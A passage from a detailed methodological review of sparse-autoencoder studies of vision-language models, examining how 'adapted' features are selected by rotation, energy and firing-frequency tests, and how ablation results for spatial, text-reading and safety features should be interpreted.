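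The overlap between the sets shows that small changes to the thresholds do not produce a very different set, but it is poor evidence that the thresholds are in the right place. The overlap is 1 at the chosen settings by definition. If only one threshold changes, the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one, and the overlap is the ratio of their sizes. For example, a stricter cosine cutoff that removed a fifth of the features would give an overlap of 0.8, whatever those features were. The number of selected features also grew smoothly as the thresholds became more lenient, so there is no sign of a gap between adapted features and the rest.

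The evidence for having some energy cutoff is better. Features with very low energy rarely contributed to spatial tasks, tended to be in the early layers and often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Batra and colleagues also report that their later results were stable across reasonable settings.

### How much of the activation comes from the image

A feature can have high visual energy without responding to anything visual. The Oxford group measures energy at text positions, so a feature that responds to the word "left" in a question can pass the test. The test also doesn't compare the new model with the old one, so a feature equally active in both can pass.

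Batra and colleagues accept that energy does not separate images from text, and they tested this on the features they report for PaliGemma 2. For each one, they took 300 test samples, left the text alone and replaced the image with another image from the test set, a plain grey image or random noise. The average activations changed as follows:

| Features | Another image | Grey image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
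| Spatial | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Safety | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Text reading | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

All three groups lost some activation under every replacement, so the image does contribute. But the spatial features kept almost 92% of their activation when there was nothing to see, so most of it must come from the words or from something common to all the inputs. These features may still carry important visual information, because an average can hide a large drop on the few tokens that determine the answer. But the figures do not justify calling them purely visual, and they cannot show that the response to images is new, because nobody ran the same test on the old model.

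### How much rotation is enough

A rule that selects the quarter of features with the lowest cosine similarity will always select some, however little has changed. If researchers retrained an SAE on the model it came from, some features would still rotate more than others, and the rule would label a quarter of all features as rotated. A fixed cutoff avoids this because it could in principle select none. Bricken and colleagues used a fixed cutoff, requiring a cosine below 0.7 on both of their paths.

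In PaliGemma 2, the cutoff for the lowest quarter is a cosine of 0.881, a turn of about 28 degrees. In the seed check, about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between two retraining runs. These cosines measure different things, because the seed check compares two retrained directions that have both moved away from the same starting point, while the rule compares one retrained direction with that starting point.

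As a simple model, suppose a feature moves only by chance, and each run pushes it in a random direction until its cosine with the old direction is c. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random pushes are almost at right angles, so the cosine between the two retrained directions is about c². A feature that reached 0.881 by chance would have a cosine of about 0.78 between runs. Batra and colleagues report how many features are above 0.9 but not how many are below 0.78, so readers can't tell from their check how much of the selected quarter is noise.

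The evidence of a systematic change is clearer for the ten main spatial features. The rule requires each of them to be below 0.881, yet their average cosine between seeds is 0.98. Both runs must therefore have turned these features in nearly the same direction, which random changes would not do. The cause could be the change of model or the change of text, because both runs used the same questions.

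The comparison that ruled out renumbering in PaliGemma 2 also sorts the features into classes. For each feature, Batra and colleagues computed its cosine with the old feature of the same number and its highest cosine with any old feature:

| Class | Best match in the old dictionary | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Same number, nearly the same direction | 410,709 | 96.41% |
| Rotated in place | Same number, but the direction has turned | 14,295 | 3.36% |
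| Relocated | A different number | 0 | 0.00% |
| Emergent | No close match | 971 | 0.23% |

Batra and colleagues do not give the cosines that separate these classes, but the counts show that this classification is far stricter than the rule about what counts as a rotation. Only 15,266 features fall outside the preserved class. Even if the adapted set included all of them, about 70,000 of its 85,000 features, or 82%, would still be preserved. In the same dictionary, 20% of features are adapted by one measure and less than 4% are changed by the other.

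The paper describes its selected features as the tail that rotated in place because nine of the top ten are in the most rotated quarter of their layer. That quarter is about seven times larger than the class called "rotated in place", so all nine could be classed as "preserved" under the stricter classification. Listing the class of each selected feature would show whether the description is correct.

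The rule also doesn't distinguish turned features from emergent ones, because both have a low cosine with the feature of the same number in the other version. The 971 emergent features are the best candidates for directions that the old model lacked, so finding out what activates them would be useful.

The rule is useful in practice because it evidently excludes features that the whole model depends on. Batra and colleagues selected features that fire more on spatial questions and keep firing under neutral prompts, first without the rule and then with it. Removing the features selected without the rule lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 percentage points on the spatial test VSR and 24.4 on general questions. With the rule, accuracy fell by 12.3 points on VSR and 0.1 on general questions.

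The remaining features need not be new for this to work. Features with a general role may keep their directions during retraining, so selecting features with low cosine similarity would be a convenient way to filter them out. Excluding features that are active on nearly all inputs might work equally well, and comparing the two filters would show whether the rotation itself matters.

### Why a warm start finds few emergent features

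The 0.23% figure is probably too low, because a new feature in a warm-started dictionary has to replace an old one. This is difficult whether or not the old feature is active on the new data.

If the old feature is in use, turning it towards something unrelated makes the reconstruction worse before it makes it better. If it is not in use, training can't move it at all. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a feature's decoder direction is

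−2 h_f(x) (x − x̂)

When a feature's activation h_f(x) is zero, neither its decoder column nor its encoder row gets any gradient from the reconstruction error. In a JumpReLU SAE, the substitute gradient can lower the threshold of a feature that almost fires, but it does nothing for a feature far below its threshold. The Oxford group measured a visual energy of exactly zero for nearly half of all features. If the same features were silent during retraining, nearly half the dictionary was unavailable for learning new features.

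Developers who train SAEs from scratch often add a step that revives inactive features, for example by resetting their weights. Neither Oxford paper describes such a step. A researcher looking for emergent features could also add a few thousand untrained features per layer to the copied dictionary. These could then represent new concepts, and the old features would keep their index numbers.

The same formula affects the measurement of rotation. Features that fire often on the training questions get many updates and can rotate a lot, while features that never fire keep a cosine of 1. The most rotated quarter therefore over-represents features that fire often on VQAv2 questions, whether or not the model has changed them.

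### Whether images need new features

A language model may not need many new features to process images. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP image encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B chat model and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because the language model could not change, any of its features that responded to an image must have existed before the adapter was trained.

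They then applied the published Gemma Scope SAEs to the image positions. In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed the image vectors badly and used an unusual number of features. Both measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. For 1,000 examples, the researchers also took the three most active features, excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three published descriptions strongly matched something in the image. The match rate rose steeply at about the same depth, by which point the model was representing images with features it had learned from text.

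The system also worked reasonably well. It scored 72.6% on POPE, a test of whether the model knows which objects are in an image, and 39.6% on the question set GQA. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, whose developers also trained the language model, scored 87% and 62%. Some of the gap may come from changes to the backbone, but LLaVA-v1.5 is also about three times larger.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found late alignment again in Gemma but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose image vectors never came to resemble text in this sense. They then added the text SAE's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss, again keeping the language model frozen. This roughly tripled the rate at which the most active text features matched the image. When they subtracted the text direction for an object at the image positions that showed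 it, or added the direction for a different object, the model's description changed accordingly. Text features can evidently carry visual content if the projector is trained to use them, but the experiment does not show that ordinary training has this effect.

*Line of Sight* gives a reason to doubt that it does. It studied LLaVA-Next, whose developers had also trained the language model on images. Adding a direction calculated from images of two classes, such as hay and pizza, changed what the model described. Directions calculated from the words for those classes did no better than random ones. In the deeper layers, human raters found more features that had the same meaning in images and text, but setting the image positions to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions, presumably because the information had already moved to the text positions.

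These results are compatible if the resemblance to text at the image positions develops too late for LLaVA-Next to use it. That model's answer depends on how the image is represented earlier and in what form it reaches the words. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for most of the classes it examined in LLaVA 1.5, the most active SAE features for images of a class overlapped with those for text of that class. The experiment was exploratory, and an overlap in activation does not show that the model uses the shared features.

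Many of MMDiff's adapted features are most likely old language features that now also respond to information from images. This would fit the large class of preserved features. If so, the most important change is in what activates the features, which can't be seen from their decoder directions.

### Following features through training

Researchers who study more than two checkpoints also have to decide when a feature is new, and some of their solutions would work here. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) compared features by their activations over a set of images. They did this both by applying one checkpoint's SAE to another checkpoint's activations and by training a separate SAE on each checkpoint and looking for the best match.

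Either test can miss a feature that is still there. A transferred SAE may fail because the feature has changed direction or split, and a separately trained SAE may have learned a different set of features. Järve and colleagues therefore used the higher of the two scores, so a feature appears missing only if both tests miss it. Researchers could check candidate emergent features in a vision-language model the same way.

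They also found that features can move between layers, mostly early in training and more often towards earlier layers. A feature that the old model computed in layer 12 might be detectable in layer 9 of the new one. MMDiff's rule compares each layer only with itself, so it could record this move as a changed feature in layer 9 even though the old model already represented the concept.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains a crosscoder on several checkpoints from a model's pretraining. The length of a feature's decoder direction for each checkpoint shows whether that checkpoint contains the feature. The study also estimates how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. This estimate covers the fourth sense of "new", because a feature can be present at one checkpoint and start to affect the task only later.

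He and colleagues applied the crosscoder design to the readout matrix, fitting one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of each model. To decide when the readout had reorganised, they combined six measures of change, including the lengths and rotations of decoder directions, into a score and looked for a period in which all six were high. They then shifted each measure in time separately, which kept its peaks but broke any coincidence between them, and compared the real score with the scores from the shifted data. Their threshold was therefore based on what chance would produce, whereas MMDiff's rule has no such calculation. In the Pythia models, the period that stood out most was between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining.

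### A control that would set the threshold

Retraining the old SAE on the unchanged model with the same data could give MMDiff such a threshold. The proposal below is modelled on Anthropic's stage D.

The simplest version is the control already suggested for the single retraining step, which gives the text backbone the VQAv2 questions without the images. It should use the same number of tokens and the same settings as the real comparison. Researchers can then divide the share of features below any given cutoff in the control by the share below that cutoff in the real comparison. The result estimates the fraction of selected features that would have been selected even without the images.

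Suppose that 15% of features fell below 0.881 in the control, compared with 25% in the real comparison. The data and the retraining could then explain about 60% of the features that count as rotated. If 0.2% fell below 0.7 in the control and 4% in the real comparison, the estimate would be only 5%, and 0.7 would be a much better cutoff. These control figures are invented, but obtaining the real ones would take little compute, since retraining on the text positions took only 3.2 million tokens for LLaVA-MORE.

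The drawback of leaving out the images is that some features may turn because visual information now reaches the words, even with the backbone's old weights. A second control would follow Venhoff and colleagues by training an adapter for the frozen backbone and running the two together on both images and questions. This control is also imperfect, because the adapter would differ from the finished model's projector and the frozen model would probably understand less of each image. A feature that turns in the real comparison but in neither control would be a strong candidate for a change in the backbone itself.

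Both controls should use several seeds and a separate cutoff for each layer, since features change direction more in some layers than in others. They would also record each feature's activation in the unchanged model on the same questions, so that the energy test could measure increases in activation. The rule could then detect old features that have begun to respond to images without changing direction.

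## Finding the changed features that serve a given task

The adapted-feature rule leaves about 51,000 features in LLaVA-MORE and 85,000 in PaliGemma 2, and most of them probably have little to do with any one skill. To find those that serve spatial reasoning, for example, Batra and colleagues run the vision-language model on ordinary and spatial questions and look for features that are active more often on the spatial ones. They then reword the questions to drop features that respond only to particular words.

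### Comparing how often a feature fires

The ordinary questions are the full validation set of VQAv2, and the spatial questions are those in VQAv2 that contain words such as "left", "above" or "behind". The text-reading questions are ones such as "what does the sign say?" about images with legible text. The safety prompts are the unsafe requests in VLSBench.

A feature fires on a token if its activation there is above zero. Its firing frequency is the share of a dataset's tokens on which it fires:

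p_f(D) = (tokens in D on which f fires) / (all tokens in D)

The frequency gap is the difference between the target questions and the baseline:

Δp_f = p_f(target) − p_f(baseline)

The odds ratio compares the odds of firing, meaning the number of tokens on which the feature fires divided by the number on which it is silent:

OR_f = (fires in target × silent in baseline) / (fires in baseline × silent in target)

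A candidate needs an odds ratio of at least 3 and a gap of at least 0.05. Suppose a feature has these invented counts:

| | Fires | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Baseline questions | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The firing frequencies are 0.09 and 0.03, so the gap is 0.06. The odds ratio is (900 × 9,700) / (300 × 9,100), or about 3.2, so the feature passes both cutoffs. A feature that rose from 40% to 55% of tokens would have a gap of 0.15 but an odds ratio of only 1.8. A feature that rose from 0.1% to 2% would have an odds ratio of about 20 but would fail because its gap is only 0.019.

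Losing rare features like the last one is a real drawback. In the LLaVA-MORE training data, each image comes with about 65 text tokens. If the counts cover only text positions, as the group's visual-energy measure does, a gap of 0.05 means firing on about three more tokens per question. A feature that fired only on the word "left" would fall short of that gap even if the word appeared once in every spatial question, and so would a feature for a single uncommon relation. The reported features have labels such as "across from", which are based on the VSR examples that activate them most strongly. If these features met the stated cutoffs, they almost certainly fire on many questions about other relations too.

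The Fisher exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if firing had nothing to do with the type of question. For the table above, this probability is very small. With so many tokens, however, even a rise from 3.0% to 3.6% would give a p-value of about 0.02. The test also overstates the evidence because it treats tokens from the same question as if they were independent. The two cutoffs probably exclude far more features than the test does.

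Testing many features also produces false positives. If none of LLaVA-MORE's 51,000 adapted features had any link to spatial questions, about 2,550 would still have a p-value below 0.05. The group therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p_i ≤ i × q / m

Here m is the number of tests and q is the share of false discoveries one will accept. The first i features pass. With m = 51,000 and q = 0.05, the thousandth-smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.001.

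*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different correction that accounts for correlations between features. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the task. A feature passes only if it predicts the task sufficiently better than its copy. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of a small Pythia model passed when the task was predicting the sentiment of film reviews.

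Neither correction helps if the two sets of questions differ in something besides the skill. The group selected the spatial questions by their words, so any feature that responds to those words is more likely to be selected. The safety comparison has a similar problem, because VLSBench requests differ from VQAv2 questions in style as well as in harmfulness.

### Replacing the question with a neutral prompt

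This problem can be serious for reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into the ordinary text. This alone raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

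A language model searched for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. For every feature, it found non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. This test is strict, since a feature could track reasoning imperfectly and still have counterexamples. Even so, a difference in activation is weak evidence of what a feature represents.

The Oxford group's filter takes the five examples that activate a candidate feature most strongly, keeps the images and replaces the questions with neutral prompts. Spatial candidates get prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged," while text-reading and safety candidates get more general ones, such as "What do you see in this picture?" A candidate passes if its activation stays above 0.01 on at least one of the five prompts. About 60% of the spatial candidates pass.

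The spatial prompts avoid words such as "left" but still ask about layout. One tells the model to explain the relative positioning of objects without naming directions, and the example in the earlier paper by Naghashyar and colleagues asks directly for the positions of objects. A feature that responds to any request about position could therefore pass the filter without using the image. The pass mark is also lenient enough that a feature active on nearly every input will meet it. The filter can remove features tied to specific words, but passing it does not show that a feature responds to what is in the picture.

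A better comparison would keep the words the same and change the answer. With VSR, researchers could pair one statement, such as "the cat is left of the dog", with a picture that makes it true and another that makes it false. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of how vision-language models decline to answer, takes a step in this direction. It compares examples on which the model abstained with examples on which it answered, instead of relying only on whether the researchers had made the question unanswerable.

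### How many features remain

After all the steps, between about 700 and 2,800 features remain for each skill:

| Model | Skill | All features | Adapted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Spatial | about 1,049,000 | about 51,000 | 711 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Spatial | about 426,000 | about 85,000 | about 1,400 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Safety | about 426,000 | about 85,000 | 1,061 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Text reading | about 426,000 | about 85,000 | 1,070 |
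| InternVL3.5-2B | Spatial | about 918,000 | about 123,000 | about 2,800 (estimate) |

The paper rounds the first total to 1,024,000. In LLaVA-MORE, the spatial set is about 0.07% of the dictionary, or one feature in 1,475.

The InternVL3.5-2B figure is an estimate because the group ran the neutral-prompt filter on only 400 of 28,955 candidates. It implies a pass rate of about 10%, far below the 60% reported for spatial candidates in general.

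The count of 28,955 features is also higher than the stated cutoffs allow. At most 50 features per layer can fire on any token of this model, so at most 1,000 per layer can each fire on at least 5% of tokens, or 28,000 across all 28 layers. For this model, the group may have relaxed the gap cutoff or counted whole questions instead of tokens.

### How much the spatial features depend on the image

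The image-replacement test described above is a more direct check than the neutral prompts. A plain grey image lowered average activation by 36.8% for the text-reading features but by only 8.3% for the spatial features, yet Batra and colleagues conclude from the test that all their features depend on image content. They also write that the grey image had the largest effect in every case, but random noise had a larger effect on the spatial features.

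The spatial result is weak partly because it has no control group. Text positions draw on the image through attention, so removing the image probably changes the activations of many features a little. Without the same measurement for randomly chosen features that are about equally active, it isn't clear that a drop of 8.3% is unusual.

Replacing the image with another from the test set changed the spatial features even less than replacing it with plain grey. If a "left of" feature mainly represented whether the cat is to the left of the dog, a picture with neither animal should affect it much more. Its activation more likely reflects which relation the question is about. Removing such a feature would still harm spatial reasoning, because the model has to identify which relation to check, so a drop in accuracy cannot show that the feature carries visual information.

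Mirroring the image would be a more precise test of features labelled "left of" or "right of", because it would reverse the correct answer while keeping the question, the objects and the image's general look the same.

### What each selection step contributes

To find out which steps matter, the group selected features from the same PaliGemma 2 dictionary with different combinations of them. They removed the selected features' directions while the model ran and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

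| Selection rule | Spatial questions (VSR) | General questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Firing comparison only | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Firing and visual energy | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Firing and neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Firing, visual energy and rotation | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All steps | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Features selected without the adapted-feature rule include some that the whole model needs. The rotation requirement excludes these, with or without the neutral prompts. Visual energy and neutral prompts don't, because a feature that is active on almost everything passes both. This is the best evidence in the paper that comparing the old and new dictionaries helps to find useful features.

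The effect on spatial questions is harder to explain. Adding the neutral prompts makes almost no difference without the rotation requirement, but increases the drop in spatial accuracy from 1.0 to 12.3 points with it. If 40% of the candidates fail the filter and have no effect, excluding them should raise the average drop to only about 1.7 points.

The way the group chose features within each set could explain the difference. The figures for the full procedure equal the averages for the ten main spatial features, which the paper ranks by how much removing each one harms spatial accuracy. If the group picked those ten from about 1,400 because removing them did the most harm, but chose the features for the other rows by odds ratio, the comparison favours the full procedure. Drawing the same number of features at random from each set would settle this.

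The paper also states that using the rotation test without the visual energy test selects no features. That can't be literally true of the rule as described, because dropping a requirement can't remove features from the set. The statement may mean that dropping the energy test adds no features.

The random control shows that the removal operation itself does little damage. But most features are rarely active, so removing random ones should have little effect. A stricter control would remove adapted features that fire as often as the selected ones but show no preference for spatial questions.

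### An SAE trained from scratch

Batra and colleagues also tested whether the comparison with the old dictionary is needed. They trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from random initial weights, so its features had no counterparts in the old dictionary, and ranked those features by odds ratio. The top ten all came from layer 5 and fired on every VSR example. Removing one of these features raised spatial accuracy by 0.2 points on average, and no single removal changed it by more than 1.4 points. Removing one of the ten main features from the warm-started dictionary lowered it by 10.1 points on average.

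This comparison is unfair because the odds ratio is misleading for features that are always active. Suppose a feature fires on all of 1,000 spatial examples and 999 of 1,000 ordinary ones. It barely distinguishes the two sets, but its odds ratio is infinite because it is never silent on a spatial example. The gap in firing rates is only 0.001, so the cutoff of 0.05 would have excluded it. Many features tied for first place in this way, and the group took its ten from among them. Counting tokens instead of whole examples would have made such ties less likely.

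The group also trained the new SAE on all token positions but the warm-started one only on text positions, and trained the new SAE far less overall. The new SAE's failure shows that odds ratios alone are a poor way to choose features from it, but it may still contain useful spatial features.

In a fairer test, the group would train the new SAE for longer on text positions, exclude features that are nearly always active, and apply the gap cutoff and the neutral prompts. It could then remove as many candidates as it did with the warm-started dictionary and use the same method to choose the ten features to report. If the new SAE still produced no effective features, the case for starting from the old dictionary would be much stronger.

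### Labelling features automatically

The group uses GPT-4o-mini to describe the selected features. For each feature, it receives up to five of the examples that activate the feature most strongly and writes one short sentence. It then uses this description to classify new examples, some that activate the feature and others drawn at random from VQAv2. The description's score is the F1 of this classification, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The description "this neuron activates for facing direction relations", written for one LLaVA-MORE feature, scored 0.8. Adding heatmaps of where the model's attention falls in the image typically raised scores by about 0.2 in early results.

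The random examples make this an easy test, since few ordinary VQAv2 questions concern spatial relations. A feature that responds to every spatial question could score well with a description that mentions only facing direction. Testing it on questions about other spatial relations would show that the description is too narrow. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual ways of selecting and validating features generally do not separate abstract features from those tied to particular tokens. The Oxford group reviews its labels by hand and treats them as a qualitative check, so its main results don't depend on them.

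### Whether activation scores predict the effect of an intervention

A feature can be much more active on spatial questions without affecting the answers. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which two parts of a model's activity always have the same value, but only the second influences the output. Any score based on activations will rate them equally. More generally, they prove that ordinary inputs can't reveal the effect of pushing a model in a direction in which those inputs never vary.

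For a model with open weights, gradients supply the missing information. If H is the model's activity, F(H) is the output of interest and Δ(H) is the change that an intervention makes to H, the expected effect is approximately

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of H. Researchers can compute it with one backward pass per prompt, then use it to estimate the effect of removing any feature at that layer.

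Guo and colleagues tested the gradient estimate on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital. They set one feature at a time to zero and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. When the likelihood changed, the gradient estimate predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the answer's probability from the feature's activation, was right in only 17–35%.

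The probe's figures are below 50% largely because it uses only the feature's activation on the last token. If the feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which counts as an error. Averaging the activation over the prompt mostly fixes this problem, but the sign of the probe's prediction still disagreed with the gradient estimate in 16–54% of cases.

The researchers also selected sets of up to ten features for 28 combinations of model and task, then removed each set on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference in average activation in 24, but this overall advantage was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Of these methods, the difference in average activation is the closest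 to the Oxford group's frequency gap, and it did about as well as the gradient on Gemma-2-2B, the backbone of PaliGemma 2.

Other studies also had mixed results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) took the 300 features with the strongest activation contrast for each model and SAE, then kept only those with a sufficient effect on the output. Between 75 and all 300 remained, so the contrast was a useful first screen, but its reliability varied. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) found closer agreement between features' responses and their effects in a driving model. Features that responded to visual edits, such as those that make the car stop, also tended to change braking as expected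 when amplified.

In the Oxford group's data, the odds ratio is only weakly related to how much a selected feature matters. Naghashyar and colleagues list the odds ratio and the effect of removal for eleven spatial features in LLaVA-MORE. The feature whose removal caused the largest drop, 15.5 points, had an odds ratio of 4.3, while removing the feature with the highest odds ratio, 9.1, caused a drop of 10.2 points. The rank correlation across all eleven is only about 0.26. But these features had already passed the selection, so the odds ratio might still help to separate them from the tens of thousands that failed.

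The Oxford group could use gradients to estimate each adapted feature's effect on both spatial and general questions, and keep the features with a large effect only on the spatial ones. A large effect on spatial questions is not enough, because the firing comparison on its own also found features with such effects, and removing them damaged the model in general. The group would still have to remove the shortlisted features to confirm the result, because gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most features in their main sample.

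## Removing a feature and tracing what activates it

Researchers test whether a model depends on a feature by removing the feature while the model runs and measuring how much worse its answers become. The result depends on exactly what they remove and at which layers.

### Zeroing, averaging and projecting

In an SAE's reconstruction, feature f contributes its activation h_f(x) times its decoder direction v. Zero-ablation subtracts this contribution from the activation vector:

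x − h_f(x) v

Mean-ablation replaces the activation with a fixed reference value m, usually the feature's average:

x + (m − h_f(x)) v

Guo and colleagues use both formulas, which start from the model's own vector x instead of the SAE's copy x̂. The formulas therefore keep the SAE's error term, x − x̂, which is the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Researchers can also run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it, and compare the two. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures single features this way. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original activations would count the SAE's reconstruction errors as effects of the feature.

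The Oxford group uses projection, which removes all activity along the feature's direction:

y − (y · v) v

Here y is the vector to edit and v has length 1. The formula doesn't contain h_f(x), so the amount it removes doesn't depend on whether the feature is active.

Feature 1 in the two-dimensional SAE described earlier shows the difference. Its decoder direction is (1, 0), and its activation is 1 on the input (4, 4) and 0 on the input (3, 4). Suppose its average activation is 0.2:

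| Input | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (3, 4) | (3.2, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3.2, 4) | (0, 4) |

Zero-ablation removes 1 unit along v from the first input and leaves the second unchanged. Projection removes 4 units from the first input and 3 from the second, even though the feature wasn't active in the second. Of the 4 units removed from the first input, feature 1 contributed 1, feature 3 contributed 3.36 and the SAE's error contributed −0.36. Projection also changes the other features' activations. On the projected vector (0, 4), feature 3's activation falls from 5.6 to 3.2 and feature 2's rises from 0 to 3.

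Projection tests whether the model uses a direction, while zero-ablation tests whether it uses one feature's contribution along that direction. Projection can remove traces of a concept that the encoder misses, for example because another feature has absorbed them. However, a drop in accuracy after projection may partly come from removing other features' contributions. Zero-ablating the same features would show how much, but neither Oxford paper reports this.

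*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that setting a feature to zero removes its output, which can test claims about its effect on later layers but not claims about which inputs activate it. The same limit applies to every other way of removing a feature.

### One layer or every layer

If researchers remove a direction at layer 9 only, later layers can write it again, for example by copying it from the image positions, which the Oxford group leaves unedited. A small drop in accuracy may then mean only that the model recovered. Batra and colleagues prevent this by projecting the direction out at the text positions in every layer. They edit the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and the residual stream at the end of each layer. From the end of the first layer onwards, the text positions in PaliGemma 2 effectively have 2,303 dimensions instead of 2,304.

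Removing the direction from every layer makes it harder to say where the damage occurs. The direction comes from the SAE for layer 9, and the same direction may represent something else in another layer. If removing it harms the answers, the cause could be in layer 3 or layer 20. The result shows that the direction is needed at the text positions in some layer, but not that the layer-9 feature is needed. Removing the direction from one layer at a time would locate the damage, and removing it only from layer 9 onwards would rule out the earlier layers.

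### Results in three models

For each reported feature, the group measured the change in accuracy on the target task, on general VQAv2 questions and on a control that shouldn't depend on the feature. For the safety features, the target measure is the attack success rate, so a drop is an improvement. All changes are in percentage points:

| Model and task | Features | Average change | Range | General questions |
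|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE, spatial | 10 | −10.1 | −15.5 to −6.4 | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| PaliGemma 2, spatial | 10 | −12.3 | −30.6 to −6.9 | −1.0 to +0.8 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, spatial | 8 | −14.6 | −17.1 to −12.3 | at most 1.5 either way |
| PaliGemma 2, text reading | 5 | −16.9 | −28.0 to −10.0 | −1.6 to +0.9 |
| PaliGemma 2, attack success | 6 | −24.0 | −28.1 to −18.0 | −0.8 to +0.9 |

For spatial features, the controls were VSR statements about non-spatial relations such as "wears". For text reading they were ordinary yes/no questions, and for safety they were 100 harmless requests from MSSBench. Results on these controls changed by at most 1.8 points in PaliGemma 2 and 2.7 in LLaVA-MORE. However, one of the ten "spatial" features in PaliGemma 2 is labelled "consists of", which is hard to tell apart from the control relations "made of" and "part of".

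The random control consisted of ten features from the layers that contain the main spatial features in PaliGemma 2. Removing them changed spatial accuracy by between −2.0 and +1.0 points. Removing even the weakest of the ten main features had an effect more than three times as large as the biggest drop in the control. The drops also seem specific. Removing the feature for "right side of" lowered accuracy on that relation by 30.6 points and didn't affect accuracy on general questions. However, this feature considerably raises the average drop for PaliGemma 2, and the average for the other nine is 10.3 points.

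The group did not match these random features to the selected ones by activity. Hoang and colleagues did when they removed small sets of features from Gemma-2-2B, the backbone of PaliGemma 2. They compared each set with 20 random sets of the same size whose features fired about as often and as strongly. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Across all their tasks and SAEs, removing matched sets lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 7.9 points, so removing active features does some damage whatever they represent. For a projection, the best match would be a direction along which the model's vectors vary as much as they do along the selected one, since projection removes everything along a direction.

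### How the choice of features affects the averages

The tables of spatial results list the features with the largest drops. The group doesn't report in either paper how many candidate features it removed before choosing these. If it removed many, some of these drops will be partly due to chance.

Suppose researchers remove 1,400 features one at a time and test the model on 100 questions after each removal. Each removal changes 10 answers, which are as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The average effect is then zero, but the largest drop from removing any one feature will typically be about 10 points, purely by chance.

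Chance is unlikely to explain all the real drops. Naghashyar and colleagues report the number of test examples for LLaVA-MORE, which ranges from 94 to 846. For the feature labelled "above", the model lost 53 correct answers out of 341, which is far too many to attribute to chance. For "across from", it lost about 12 out of 94, so that result is much less secure.

The choice of questions also increases the averages. The group tested each feature on a subset of VSR built from the examples that activate it most strongly. This is a sensible way to find out what a feature is for, but the 10.1-point average is taken over ten different subsets. Removing one feature wouldn't necessarily lower accuracy on VSR as a whole by 10 points. The papers also don't report how removing a feature affects questions about other relations. If removing the "left of" feature harmed questions about "above" just as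 much, the label would be too narrow.

The February paper also gives the change in probability, presumably that of the correct answer. For the feature labelled "under", accuracy fell by 10.9 points but the average probability fell by only 0.03, which suggests that "true" and "false" had similar probabilities for many of the lost answers. Removing the feature could have this effect without destroying any spatial information if it made the model slightly more likely to answer "false" and most statements in the subset were true. The general questions would reveal a large shift towards "false" but might miss a small one, because the model may give those answers with higher probability. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements would show whether such a shift explains the drop.

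A held-out evaluation would remove the advantage of choosing features and testing them on the same examples. Guo and colleagues, for instance, selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. The Oxford group could split VSR by image, choose the features and their relations on one half, and report the drops on the other. Luck in the first half would not carry over to the second, so the difference between the drops on the two halves would show how much the selection had inflated the results. The group could also use the held-out half to compute confidence intervals, which the tables lack.

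### Unsafe answers and collapsed answers

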